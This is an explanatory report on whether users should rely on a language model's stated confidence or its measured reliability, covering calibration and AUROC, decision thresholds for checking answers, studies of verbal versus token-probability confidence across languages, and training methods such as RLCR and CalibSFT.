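# Should users rely on an AI's verbal confidence or its behavioural reliability?

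## What the signals are and when relying on an answer is appropriate

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in fluent text that reads much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A user usually gets a single answer and, without already knowing the correct one, has no direct way to tell whether it is right. Acting on a wrong answer can cause harm. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) recounts the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had filed court opinions that an AI system had invented.

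A user can act on an AI's answer, check it first, or set it aside. To choose well, the user needs to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Four signals can provide an estimate: verbal confidence, token probability, answer agreement and behavioural reliability. These signals often disagree, so the system's designer has to decide which to show the user.

### The four signals

*Verbal confidence* is what an AI writes about how sure it is of an answer, as a number ("90%") or in words ("I am fairly sure"). It describes one answer, and anyone who can read the answer can read it too. Often someone has to ask for it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers showed a model the question, the answer options and its own earlier answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. Hedges and expressions of doubt also count as verbal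 confidence, because they reach the user as words. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, call them "behavioral signals", which are different from behavioural reliability.

*Token probability* comes from inside the model. A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.684. Long answers score low because more probabilities are multiplied together, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. In this example, the result is 0.88.

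This figure also describes a single answer, but it depends on the wording as much as on the fact. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, point out that many strings can express the same answer, so the probability of one dose is split between "5 mg" and "five milligrams". They add that training on human preferences skews token probabilities, and that nobody can sum them over every possible correct reply.

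Ordinary users almost never see token probabilities, and developers see them less than they used to. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published) on their own machines can read them, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, checked the programming interfaces of the main closed models and found that Anthropic's Claude has never returned token probabilities and that Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens per step, down from twenty with GPT-4o. Seven of the nine models tested in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) did not expose them.

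*Answer agreement* is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. If seven runs out of ten give 5 mg and three give 50 mg, agreement on 5 mg is 0.7. Measuring agreement for a single question requires repeated runs and a way to decide which replies mean the same thing, but no access to the model's internals. A user with only one answer doesn't see this agreement unless they ask again or the interface does so for them. Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence in a specific answer from uncertainty, which concerns the spread over all answers. If the three other runs had each given a different dose, confidence in 5 mg would still be 0.7, but uncertainty would be greater.

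*Behavioural reliability* is how often a system is right on a defined kind of case and how consistent its answers are when requests are repeated or reworded. It is an average over many answers. The people who tested the system know its reliability, while users learn of it either from a figure they are given (*reported accuracy*) or from the system's results on cases they have worked on themselves (*observed accuracy*).

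Some researchers use "reliability" for a wider set of properties that excludes accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take their scheme from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. It has four parts: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed wording or conditions, predictability (whether confidence tracks success), and safety, meaning limited harm when the system fails. Their consistency measure shows why consistency needs separating from correctness. They run each task several times and score it (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Answer agreement can also be perfect when the answer is wrong, as when a model answers 50 mg ten times out of ten and the right dose is 5 mg.

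A different weakness of an average is that it gives the same estimate for every question in a class. If a system is right on 90% of dosing questions, the estimate is 90% for easy and tricky ones alike. Testers can make the figure fit the case better by narrowing the class, for example to children's doses, but it still doesn't help users distinguish between answers within that class. The other three signals can in principle do so, but finding out whether they do takes two separate measurements.

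### Calibration and discrimination in one example

In an invented example, a drug-dosing assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It labels each answer either "95% sure" or "80% sure".

| Verbal confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "95% sure" | 900 | 828 | 72 | 92% |
| "80% sure" | 100 | 72 | 28 | 72% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and results: of answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The assistant is somewhat overconfident at both levels, by 3 points and by 8. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) averages such gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

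ECE = 0.9 × |0.92 − 0.95| + 0.1 × |0.72 − 0.80| = 0.027 + 0.008 = 0.035

Zero is perfect, so this is fairly good. (With confidence values spread over the whole scale, the analyst must first sort them into groups, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the result depends on how.)

*Discrimination* is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 900 right and 100 wrong answers make 90,000 pairs. In 828 × 28 = 23,184 of them the right answer has the higher confidence. In 72 × 72 = 5,184 the wrong one does. The remaining 61,632 are ties. So:

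AUROC = (23,184 + 61,632 / 2) / 90,000 = 0.60

The confidence labels are a weak guide to which answers are wrong. Of the 100 wrong answers, 72 are labelled "95% sure", so a user who checks only the "80% sure" answers will find 28 errors.

The formulas in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense and in Rabanser and colleagues give no credit for ties, because they count only pairs in which the right answer has a strictly higher score. Applied literally to this example, they give 0.26, which looks far worse than chance. The treatment of ties hardly matters with finely graded scores, but it matters a great deal for verbal confidence, which tends to cluster on a few round numbers.

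An assistant's stated confidence can be well calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers, and vice versa. If an assistant that is right 90% of the time wrote "90% sure" after every answer, its ECE would be 0 but its AUROC would be 0.5, so its stated confidence would not help users choose which answers to check. If it instead wrote "60% sure" after every right answer and "50% sure" after every wrong one, its AUROC would be 1 but its ECE would be 0.41.

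The second assistant is much easier to fix. *Recalibration* replaces a raw confidence value with the accuracy measured on past answers that had that value. For that assistant, it would change 60% to 100% and 50% to 0%. In the original example, it changes "95% sure" to 92% and "80% sure" to 72%. The ECE on those 1,000 answers falls to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.60 because the order of the answers has not changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than ECE in deployment because it doesn't measure whether confidence values match actual accuracy. For a user deciding which answers to check, AUROC seems more useful, because recalibration can correct the confidence values but can't fix a poor ranking, which leaves wrong answers mixed in with right ones.

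A third measure, the *Brier score*, reflects both properties. It is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better. The assistant scores 0.088, and the one that always writes "90% sure" scores 0.090. By this measure, using two levels of verbal confidence is only slightly better than always stating the average accuracy.

### Trust, reliance and luck

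Biswas and Lin draw on human factors research to distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is an act. They studied 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the user's next message asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user went ahead without any visible check, though the transcripts don't show whether these users had doubts or looked the matter up elsewhere. For a high-stakes decision, reliance is what matters, so a display that increases users' trust helps only if they also choose correctly which answers to accept and which to check.

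*Appropriate reliance* means accepting the AI's answer when the available evidence favours doing so, and checking or rejecting it otherwise. *Overreliance* is accepting answers that should have been checked or rejected, and *underreliance* is rejecting answers that should have been accepted.

The words "on the evidence available" are contested. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a common definition based on whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Much of the research counts reliance as appropriate if the user accepted an answer that turned out right or rejected one that turned out wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object that it confuses good decisions with good luck. If a person is right 60% of the time on some task and the AI 99.999% of the time, an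 unsure person chooses well by deferring to the AI, yet the outcome-graded definition counts that choice as inappropriate when the AI errs. Similarly, if two loan applications have identical details and receive identical AI advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, the same decision is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which accepting the AI's answer is appropriate when the user should expect it to be better than their own.

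Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from decision theory in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*. In their example, a doctor examines a photograph of a skin condition whose features most often go with melanoma, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. Scoring the decision by the diagnosis marks it as a mistake, even though the doctor reasoned correctly from the photograph. Scoring it this way also ignores that missing a melanoma is so much worse than a needless referral that following up can be right even when psoriasis is more likely.

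Outcome grading can even get the direction of the error wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe studies in which people with AI help did better than people alone and worse than the AI alone. That pattern suggests that they relied on the AI too little. Yet when the researchers counted outcomes, most of the loss came from accepting wrong answers, which the usual definition calls overreliance. Guo and colleagues compare the user instead with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall in two: accepting too many or too few of the AI's answers, and accepting the wrong ones. The dosing example shows the second kind. A user who checks 100 answers picked at random will find about 10 errors. One who checks the 100 marked "80% sure" will find 28. Both rely on the assistant equally often. (In a study,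 only cases where the user and the AI first disagree can reveal reliance, because a user who already agreed has nothing to change.)

### When to accept an answer unchecked

Let q be the chance that the answer is right. Suppose that a check costs c and always ends with the right answer, and that acting on a wrong answer costs L. Accepting the answer unchecked has an expected cost of (1 − q)L, and checking it costs c. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − q)L < c, which means when

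q > 1 − c/L

If an error is ten times as bad as having to check an answer, the user should accept answers without checking when they have more than a 90% chance of being right. If an error is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is 99%, and if it is a thousand times as bad, 99.9%.

In the dosing example, a user with a threshold of 90% should accept the "95% sure" answers, which are right 92% of the time, and check the others. At a threshold of 99%, the user should check all 1,000 answers, whatever the assistant's confidence. If an error is only three times as bad as a check, the user should accept every answer, since even the "80% sure" ones are reliable enough. The confidence changes the right action only for thresholds between 72% and 92%, when an error is between about 3.6 and 12.5 times as bad as a check. Many medical errors are far more than 12.5 times as bad.

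Taking the assistant's numbers at face value can also mislead. If an error is sixteen times as bad as having to check an answer, the threshold for relying on an answer unchecked is 93.75%. Answers marked "95% sure" appear to clear it, but their measured accuracy is 92%, so a user who trusts the label would wrongly skip the check on 900 answers out of 1,000, even though the ECE is only 0.035. Using average accuracy alone avoids this mistake but leads to the same choice for every answer. Fok and Weld observe that someone who defers purely on past performance can never do better than the stronger of the two, person or AI, would alone.

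The effort of checking an answer matters as much as the chance that it is wrong. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that this effort is often the real limit on deployment. If checking an extracted figure takes much less work than finding it, a tool is worth using even when people check everything. But checking a judgement can take nearly as much work as making it afresh, and then a tool isn't worth using if people have to check all its output.

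Checks also miss errors. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, supposes that an answer still has a probability r of being wrong after a person has reviewed it. Review then costs c + rL, and it is worth having only if

q < 1 − r − c/L

Imperfect checking therefore lowers the confidence needed to accept an answer without review. If reviewers leave 8% of answers wrong, reviewing the "95% sure" group gains nothing, because 8% of those answers are already wrong. This does not make the answers safer, so when errors are serious, the sensible response is a better check. Lonkar also concludes that no single confidence threshold can suit cases that differ in stakes, review costs and reviewers' skill.

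Users sometimes have both an easy check, such as an automatic dose-range test, and a more demanding one, such as a call to a pharmacist. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy in this case has two thresholds on the easy check's score. The user accepts answers that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and uses the more demanding check for those in between.

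The q in the rule has to be the chance that the answer is right given everything the user knows, which the system may not be able to supply. Hullman and colleagues show that a calibrated probability is enough for a good decision only if the user has no relevant information that the model lacks. Experts often have such information. Suppose that 100 of the "95% sure" answers concern patients who the prescriber knows have kidney failure, that the assistant wasn't told this, and that 40 of those answers are wrong. The other 800 contain 32 errors. The group as a whole is still right 92% of the time, but the answers are right 60% of the time for patients with kidney failure and 96% of the time for the rest. With a threshold of 90%, the prescriber ought to check the first kind and accept the second.

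Good judgement by the user does not always solve this. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider users who become more willing to act as their own confidence or the AI's rises. They prove that all such users can decide worse than they could have, even when the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated. This is because the AI's confidence is correct only on average across all levels of user confidence. Among cases where the user is doubtful, for example, it can be wrong, and higher AI confidence can even go with a lower chance of being right. They propose calibrating the AI's confidence separately at each level of user confidence, which guarantees that some policy of acting more readily as either confidence rises is close to optimal. Data from four tasks with human decision-makers suggest that people decide better when the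 AI's confidence is aligned with theirs in this way. To apply this method, a developer has to record how confident users were before they saw the AI's answer, which few systems ask them.

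## Testing what the AI says about its own confidence

Verbal confidence is the easiest of the four signals to collect because any user can ask the model how sure it is, but the answer depends a good deal on how they ask.

### Ways of asking

The most direct way to test an AI's stated confidence is to ask for a number along with the answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on four-option questions, asking for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100. A model that is purely guessing should give 25. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the probabilities when they did not add up to 1.

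Researchers can also ask for the rating in a separate request, after the model has answered. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, did this in two formats, a whole number from 0 to 100 and a scale of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each label covers a tenth of the range, so "Highly likely" counts as 0.85.

The models ranked the same answers differently when they rated their confidence with labels rather than numbers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the rank correlation between a model's two sets of ratings was between 0.36 and 0.51, where 1 would mean an identical order. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it was as low as 0.03 for one model. Testers can therefore learn little about one format by testing another, and they should use the format that users will see.

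Some testers ask a model how confident it is before it answers. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used one prompt that asks the model to rate its confidence of getting a question right, without answering it. Such a rating applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, so it cannot reflect a mistake on a question the model usually gets right.

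In ordinary use nobody asks the AI for a rating, so users see only phrases such as "I believe" or "most likely". To test these phrases, researchers have to turn them into numbers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini write answers with varying degrees of certainty in seven languages. For each language, seven to ten native speakers marked the lowest and highest probability that each phrase conveyed, and the researchers fitted a probability distribution to their marks. They estimated the value of a new phrase from the most similar phrases in the collection, with an average error of about 0.075. They then tested models that they had prompted to hedge, so the results may not carry over to hedges that a chatbot adds unasked.

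### Comparing ratings with results

The tester asks the AI several hundred questions with known answers, ideally of the kind it will face in use, and has it rate its confidence in each answer. The tester then marks the answers right or wrong, groups them by rating, and compares each group's rating with its share of right answers.

The result can change depending on how researchers group the ratings and how they handle cases where the model gives no usable rating. Michael and colleagues used ten equal intervals and put ratings of exactly 1.0 in a separate group, because a false claim of certainty is a distinctive kind of error. The ConfidenceBench researchers scored a refusal as a random guess at 25%, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. Unusable ratings can be common enough to matter a lot. In Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight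 model from Google, gave a valid number for only 296 of 500 MMLU-Pro questions.

Those 296 ratings also show the typical failure. The model gave a rating of 100 to 292 of its answers, but only about 60% of all the answers were right. The ratings had an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.50. About 118 answers were wrong, yet a user who checked every answer rated below 100 would have checked only four answers. Recalibration would turn "100" into roughly 60, which would match the average accuracy but still wouldn't help the user choose which answers to check.

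Counting how often each value occurs reveals this crowding before anyone computes an ECE. Ratings can also cluster in other ways. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all its ratings either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. The models Terranova and colleagues tested favoured multiples of 5.

### Frontier and reasoning models

Some recent models do much better. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 spread its confidence ratings over the whole scale, and the share of right answers rose steadily with the rating. Its Brier score was 0.103, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Someone who guessed at random and always wrote 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse, including Flash-Lite at 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

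The Brier score rewards right answers as well as accurate confidence ratings, so part of the ranking reflects which models answered more questions correctly. The 200 questions are also unusual. They include questions about the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter* and the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It is probably easier for a model to give such a question a low confidence rating than to spot a subtle error in a plausible professional answer.

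Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, seems to help. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. Newer models were not always better, as with Flash-Lite.

Michael and colleagues tested 11 somewhat older models, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their answers an 88% chance of being right, and 79% were right. That modest gap averages over large errors in both directions. Most models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and underconfident on easy science questions. Psychologists have long found the same *hard-easy effect* in people. The simplest explanation is that accuracy falls faster than confidence as questions get harder, so a noisy rating is too high on hard questions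 and too low on easy ones.

The researchers built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. Each question gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables give the true probability. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. For every 10 points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 7 points in ordinary chat models but by less than 2 in reasoning models. Average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.150 for the chat models and 0.037 for the reasoning models. However, LifeEval questions state the margin, which is a clear clue to their difficulty, and legal or medical questions seldom include such a clue.

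A far harder test gave a far worse result. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, set ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to work on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its stated probability of resolving a conjecture averaged 61.7%, and it resolved 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513, practically the whole of that gap, and the Brier score was 0.351. A forecaster who knew the overall success rate and gave every conjecture 10.3% would have scored 0.092. Even so, the AUROC was 0.714, so the ratings were of some use for deciding which conjectures to try first. (The attempts had no fixed budget, and more effort might have resolved more conjectures.)

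Testing a model's calibration on one set of questions does not establish its calibration on a harder set. A model may be slightly underconfident on exam questions it mostly gets right but badly overconfident on the difficult cases where users most want a warning.

### Confidence in an answer and readiness to give it

Verbal confidence matches correctness only loosely, so it may reflect something else. Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested this with a design adapted from rodent experiments in which the animal makes a choice, then either waits for its reward or gives up and starts a new trial.

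In the first stage, the model answers a question and then, in a separate request, rates its answer. Neither prompt mentions the second stage. In that stage, the model sees the question and its answer again, without the rating, and must either commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain, which sends "I don't know" instead. Each rating can then be used to predict whether the answer was right and whether the model committed to it.

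For comparison, Kumaran used the token probability of the chosen option. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so Kumaran divided their logarithms by a constant *T* and converted the results back into probabilities that sum to 1. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The values of *T* that gave the lowest ECE on a separate set of questions were between 3.4 and 7.8.

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B each answered two question sets without reasoning first, giving eight combinations of model and question set. The last column below shows what Kumaran calls the decision–truth gap, which is the AUROC for predicting abstention minus the AUROC for predicting correctness.

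| Signal | AUROC for correctness | ECE | Median decision–truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rating | 0.53–0.65 | 0.09–0.41 | +0.13 |
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.68 | 0.18–0.50 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62–0.80 | 0.02–0.07 | +0.02 |

(The median for numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where nearly every rating was 100.) The ECE column favours token probability because Kumaran recalibrated only that signal. The AUROC column is unaffected, since recalibrating the ratings would not change their order. Both kinds of rating predicted the model's later decision clearly better than they predicted the truth, while token probability predicted the two about equally well.

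The gap between how well a rating predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness proves little on its own. If the rating were only a rough estimate of correctness, and the model abstained whenever that estimate was low, the rating would still predict abstention better, because the estimate would determine whether the model abstains but not whether its answer is correct.

Kumaran therefore used a linear regression to remove the part of each rating that token probability could account for, then tested whether the remainder held further evidence about correctness. A higher remainder did not go with more right answers. For labelled ratings, the remainder predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median AUROC of 0.49, but it predicted abstention with a median of 0.64. In some combinations, answers with a lower remainder were more often right. When Kumaran instead removed from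 token probability the part that the labelled rating could account for, the remainder still predicted correctness at 0.69 and abstention at 0.63.

Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit, that is unrelated to correctness. The residuals don't fully support this conclusion. If the model based both its rating and its decision whether to abstain on a single faulty internal estimate of correctness, errors in that estimate would affect both, and the residuals would predict abstention in the same way. The distinction hardly matters to a user, because in these models the labelled rating added almost no information about correctness beyond the token probability.

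Evidence from a model's internal activations supports the link between confidence and commitment. Kumaran trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on Gemma 4's activations just after it answered and before it was asked to commit or abstain. One probe predicted the model's decision with an AUROC of 0.94. Another, trained to predict correctness, reached only 0.66. When Kumaran altered the activations along a direction specific to low verbal confidence, the model abstained more often.

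The wording of the second stage did not cause this result. The standard prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe. Without that warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the ratings still predicted its decisions better than they predicted correctness.

Four reasoning models showed the same pattern on four question sets, two of them very hard. The gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16. But the labelled rating predicted correctness better than token probability in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could obtain both signals. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, for example, the rating's AUROC was 0.70, against 0.54 for token probability. A reasoning model has usually settled on its answer in the preceding text, so the probability of the final token reveals little about earlier uncertainty.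 The advantage of token probability in the table may therefore not hold for reasoning models.

The study has other limits. Most of the questions were multiple choice, the probes covered only two Gemma models, and the decision to commit had no real consequences. None of the models was among the strongest available in late 2026.

Still, the result matters to users because a chatbot mostly displays answers that it was ready to give. If high confidence mainly separates the answers a model would give from those it would withhold, it is less useful for identifying which displayed answers are wrong. Kumaran's averages are consistent with this. Among answers to which the models committed, mean verbal confidence tended to be similar for right and wrong ones.

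### What the model holds and what it writes

A model may have better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence suggests. Miao and Ungar trained probes on the internal activations of three small open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often the model gets a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes found a usable signal, but the two signals lay in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment).

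Miao and Ungar could also change the stated confidence directly. Strengthening the confidence direction in Mistral-7B raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 99%, and weakening it lowered the average to 23%. The model was only rating its chances on the problems in these runs, so its stated confidence changed without any change in what it could solve. They propose reading the model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steering the stated confidence to match, which they report improves calibration four- to sevenfold. This requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots do not have.

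They also found that the way the model is asked affects what happens inside it. Using a different way of computing the two directions, they measured a similarity of up to +0.26 when Qwen2.5-7B only rated its confidence. When it solved the problem and rated itself in one reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning the directions were opposed. This is a reason to ask for the rating separately, but not yet a strong one, because the evidence comes from small models and Kumaran's ratings were poor even though they were requested separately.

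The two studies differ on how much information about its own accuracy a model holds beyond what is already visible. Kumaran's correctness probe did no better than the visible confidence signals combined, whereas Miao and Ungar describe well-calibrated knowledge that the model fails to express. This may be partly because Miao and Ungar looked at success over 50 attempts, which mainly measures how difficult a question is for the model. That is likely to be easier to detect than whether one particular answer is wrong.

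### Languages other than English

Terranova and colleagues compared verbal confidence, expressed as hedges or numbers, with token probability and answer agreement in 23 open-weight models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probability was the best calibrated, followed by answer agreement, hedges and then numbers. When the models answered in their own words, hedges did slightly better than token probability, but neither was usable, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.49 and 0.54 respectively. Researchers still dispute whether hedges or token probability is better calibrated in general.

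Calibration was better in English than in most of the other languages. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into doubtful phrases than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers read less confidence into confident ones. A hedge that suits English readers may therefore mislead others when translated.

The same study offers some support for verbal confidence. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows requests, consistently improved the calibration of numbers and hedges but worsened the calibration of token probability and answer agreement. Terranova and colleagues attribute the verbal gain to better instruction-following and better-structured output. If they are right, tuned models may have become better at filling in a rating without becoming better at detecting their own errors.

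Verbal confidence is less reliable in less-resourced languages. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) compared English with 16 African languages on translated exam questions. Across seven models, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 in English and 0.54 in the African languages, barely above chance. It was also worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages, with an ECE of 0.56 against 0.43, while in English the two were about equal. Recalibrating for each language cut the verbal ECE to 0.04 but left the AUROC near chance. A deployer who looked only at the recalibrated ECE could easily mistake verbal confidence for a usable signal.

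Grimbly also measured the practical effect, using token probability, the better of the two signals. If a model answered African-language questions starting with those it was most confident about, and passed the rest to a person, it could answer 7.6% of the questions without exceeding its English error rate. A perfect ranking of the same answers would raise this to 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the questions it has to pass on.

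Difficulty explains some of this gap. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, token probability was no better at ranking answers in English than in the African languages. Most of the gap remained when Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, but the models still got fewer of these right in the African languages, so Grimbly could not separate the effect of a weaker confidence signal from that of harder questions. Either way, token probability is least informative for the users who most often get wrong answers.

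### Why it may still be worth having, and how training improves it

Despite these faults, verbal confidence is often the only indication a user or small developer can get of whether a particular answer is correct. In reasoning models, it can also be as good an indication as the probability of the final token, or a better one.

Developers can also train models to give better ratings. One approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. In a method called RLCR, the reward for an answer is

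R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong answer at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% only −0.01. The model does best by being right and by stating its true chance of being right.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model's tendency to state high confidence makes it harder to train the model to state low confidence when appropriate. Before RLCR training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, and their confidence clustered at high values even for wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from a confidence value equals the gap between that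 value's expected reward and the model's average reward, multiplied by how often the model already uses the value. If a model writes "30%" once in a hundred answers, the push is a hundredth of the gap, even when 30% is the right confidence. After RLCR training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on prepared examples before the reinforcement learning begins. It has four steps.

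1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and an automatic checker marks the answers. Let q be the share that are right.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between q and its own result: c* = 0.5q + 0.5z. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, q is 0.6, so the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, which matches the model's real success rate on that question.
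3. In the raw collection, 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, because the model gets many questions always right or always wrong. The developer therefore draws the same number of answers for each target value, so that the model practises the whole scale.
4. The model trains on the confidence values of all the answers, but on the reasoning only of the right ones. It thus learns to write a low number after a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

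Reinforcement learning with the reward above comes next. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model trained only on mathematics. The results are averaged over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
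| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

With both stages, accuracy rose from 59% to 67% on mathematics and stayed at about 45% on the other tests. On the other tests, the ECE fell by about as much as it did on mathematics, but the AUROC rose by less than half as much. An ECE of 0.18 is still too high for anyone to take the AI's stated confidence at face value, and with an AUROC of 0.71, many wrong answers still get higher confidence than right ones. CalibSFT alone made the ranking worse outside mathematics.

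The format again made a difference when Wang and colleagues repeated the training with the words "low", "medium" and "high" in place of percentages. On mathematics, the ECE was 0.16 and the AUROC 0.80, compared with 0.09 and 0.86 for percentages in steps of one point. Three words cannot express as many distinctions as percentages can, however well the model learns to use them.

A smaller experiment shows how easily such training can fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, which gave its top confidence rating to 97.7% of its answers although only 57.2% were right. The preregistered plan was to have the model answer each question ten times, then train it to state the share of right answers as its confidence. To avoid teaching the model errors, Cacioli kept only questions on which its most frequent answer was correct, which removed nearly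 all the low-confidence examples. After training, the model still stated 95% confidence in almost every answer, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

Cacioli then put the excluded questions back, which was not in the original plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same confidence values in shuffled order stayed at chance, so the gain did not come from practice with the format alone. The improved model used almost only two ratings. Its "95%" answers were right 77% of the time and its "5%" answers 22% of the time. By the 1 − c/L rule, a user should accept even the "95%" answers unchecked only if an error costs less than about 4.4 times as much as a check. Although the training made the model's ratings better at flagging errors, it also cut its accuracy on trivia questions from 57.2% to 49.7%.

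## Reading confidence from token probabilities and repeated answers

A developer can estimate a model's confidence from token probabilities or from how often its repeated answers agree, without asking the model to rate itself. Neither number is the chance that the answer is right.

### From token probabilities to a score

The simplest case is a multiple-choice question that the model answers with one letter. The software reads the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Suppose B gets 0.60, A 0.15, C 0.05 and D almost nothing, while the other 0.20 goes to tokens that are not option letters, such as a space or the opening word of a sentence. The raw score for B is 0.60. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also uses a normalised score, which divides the raw score by the letters' total of 0.80 to give 0.75. The two scores can rank answers differently across questions because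 the share that goes to other tokens varies.

A longer answer has no single token whose probability gives the model's confidence, so researchers usually use the length-normalised probability, which is the T-th root from the first section. This average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. For example, if an answer has ten filler tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and one token stating the dose with a probability of 0.5, its score is 0.93. An interface that highlights uncertain words could show the user that the dose is uncertain.

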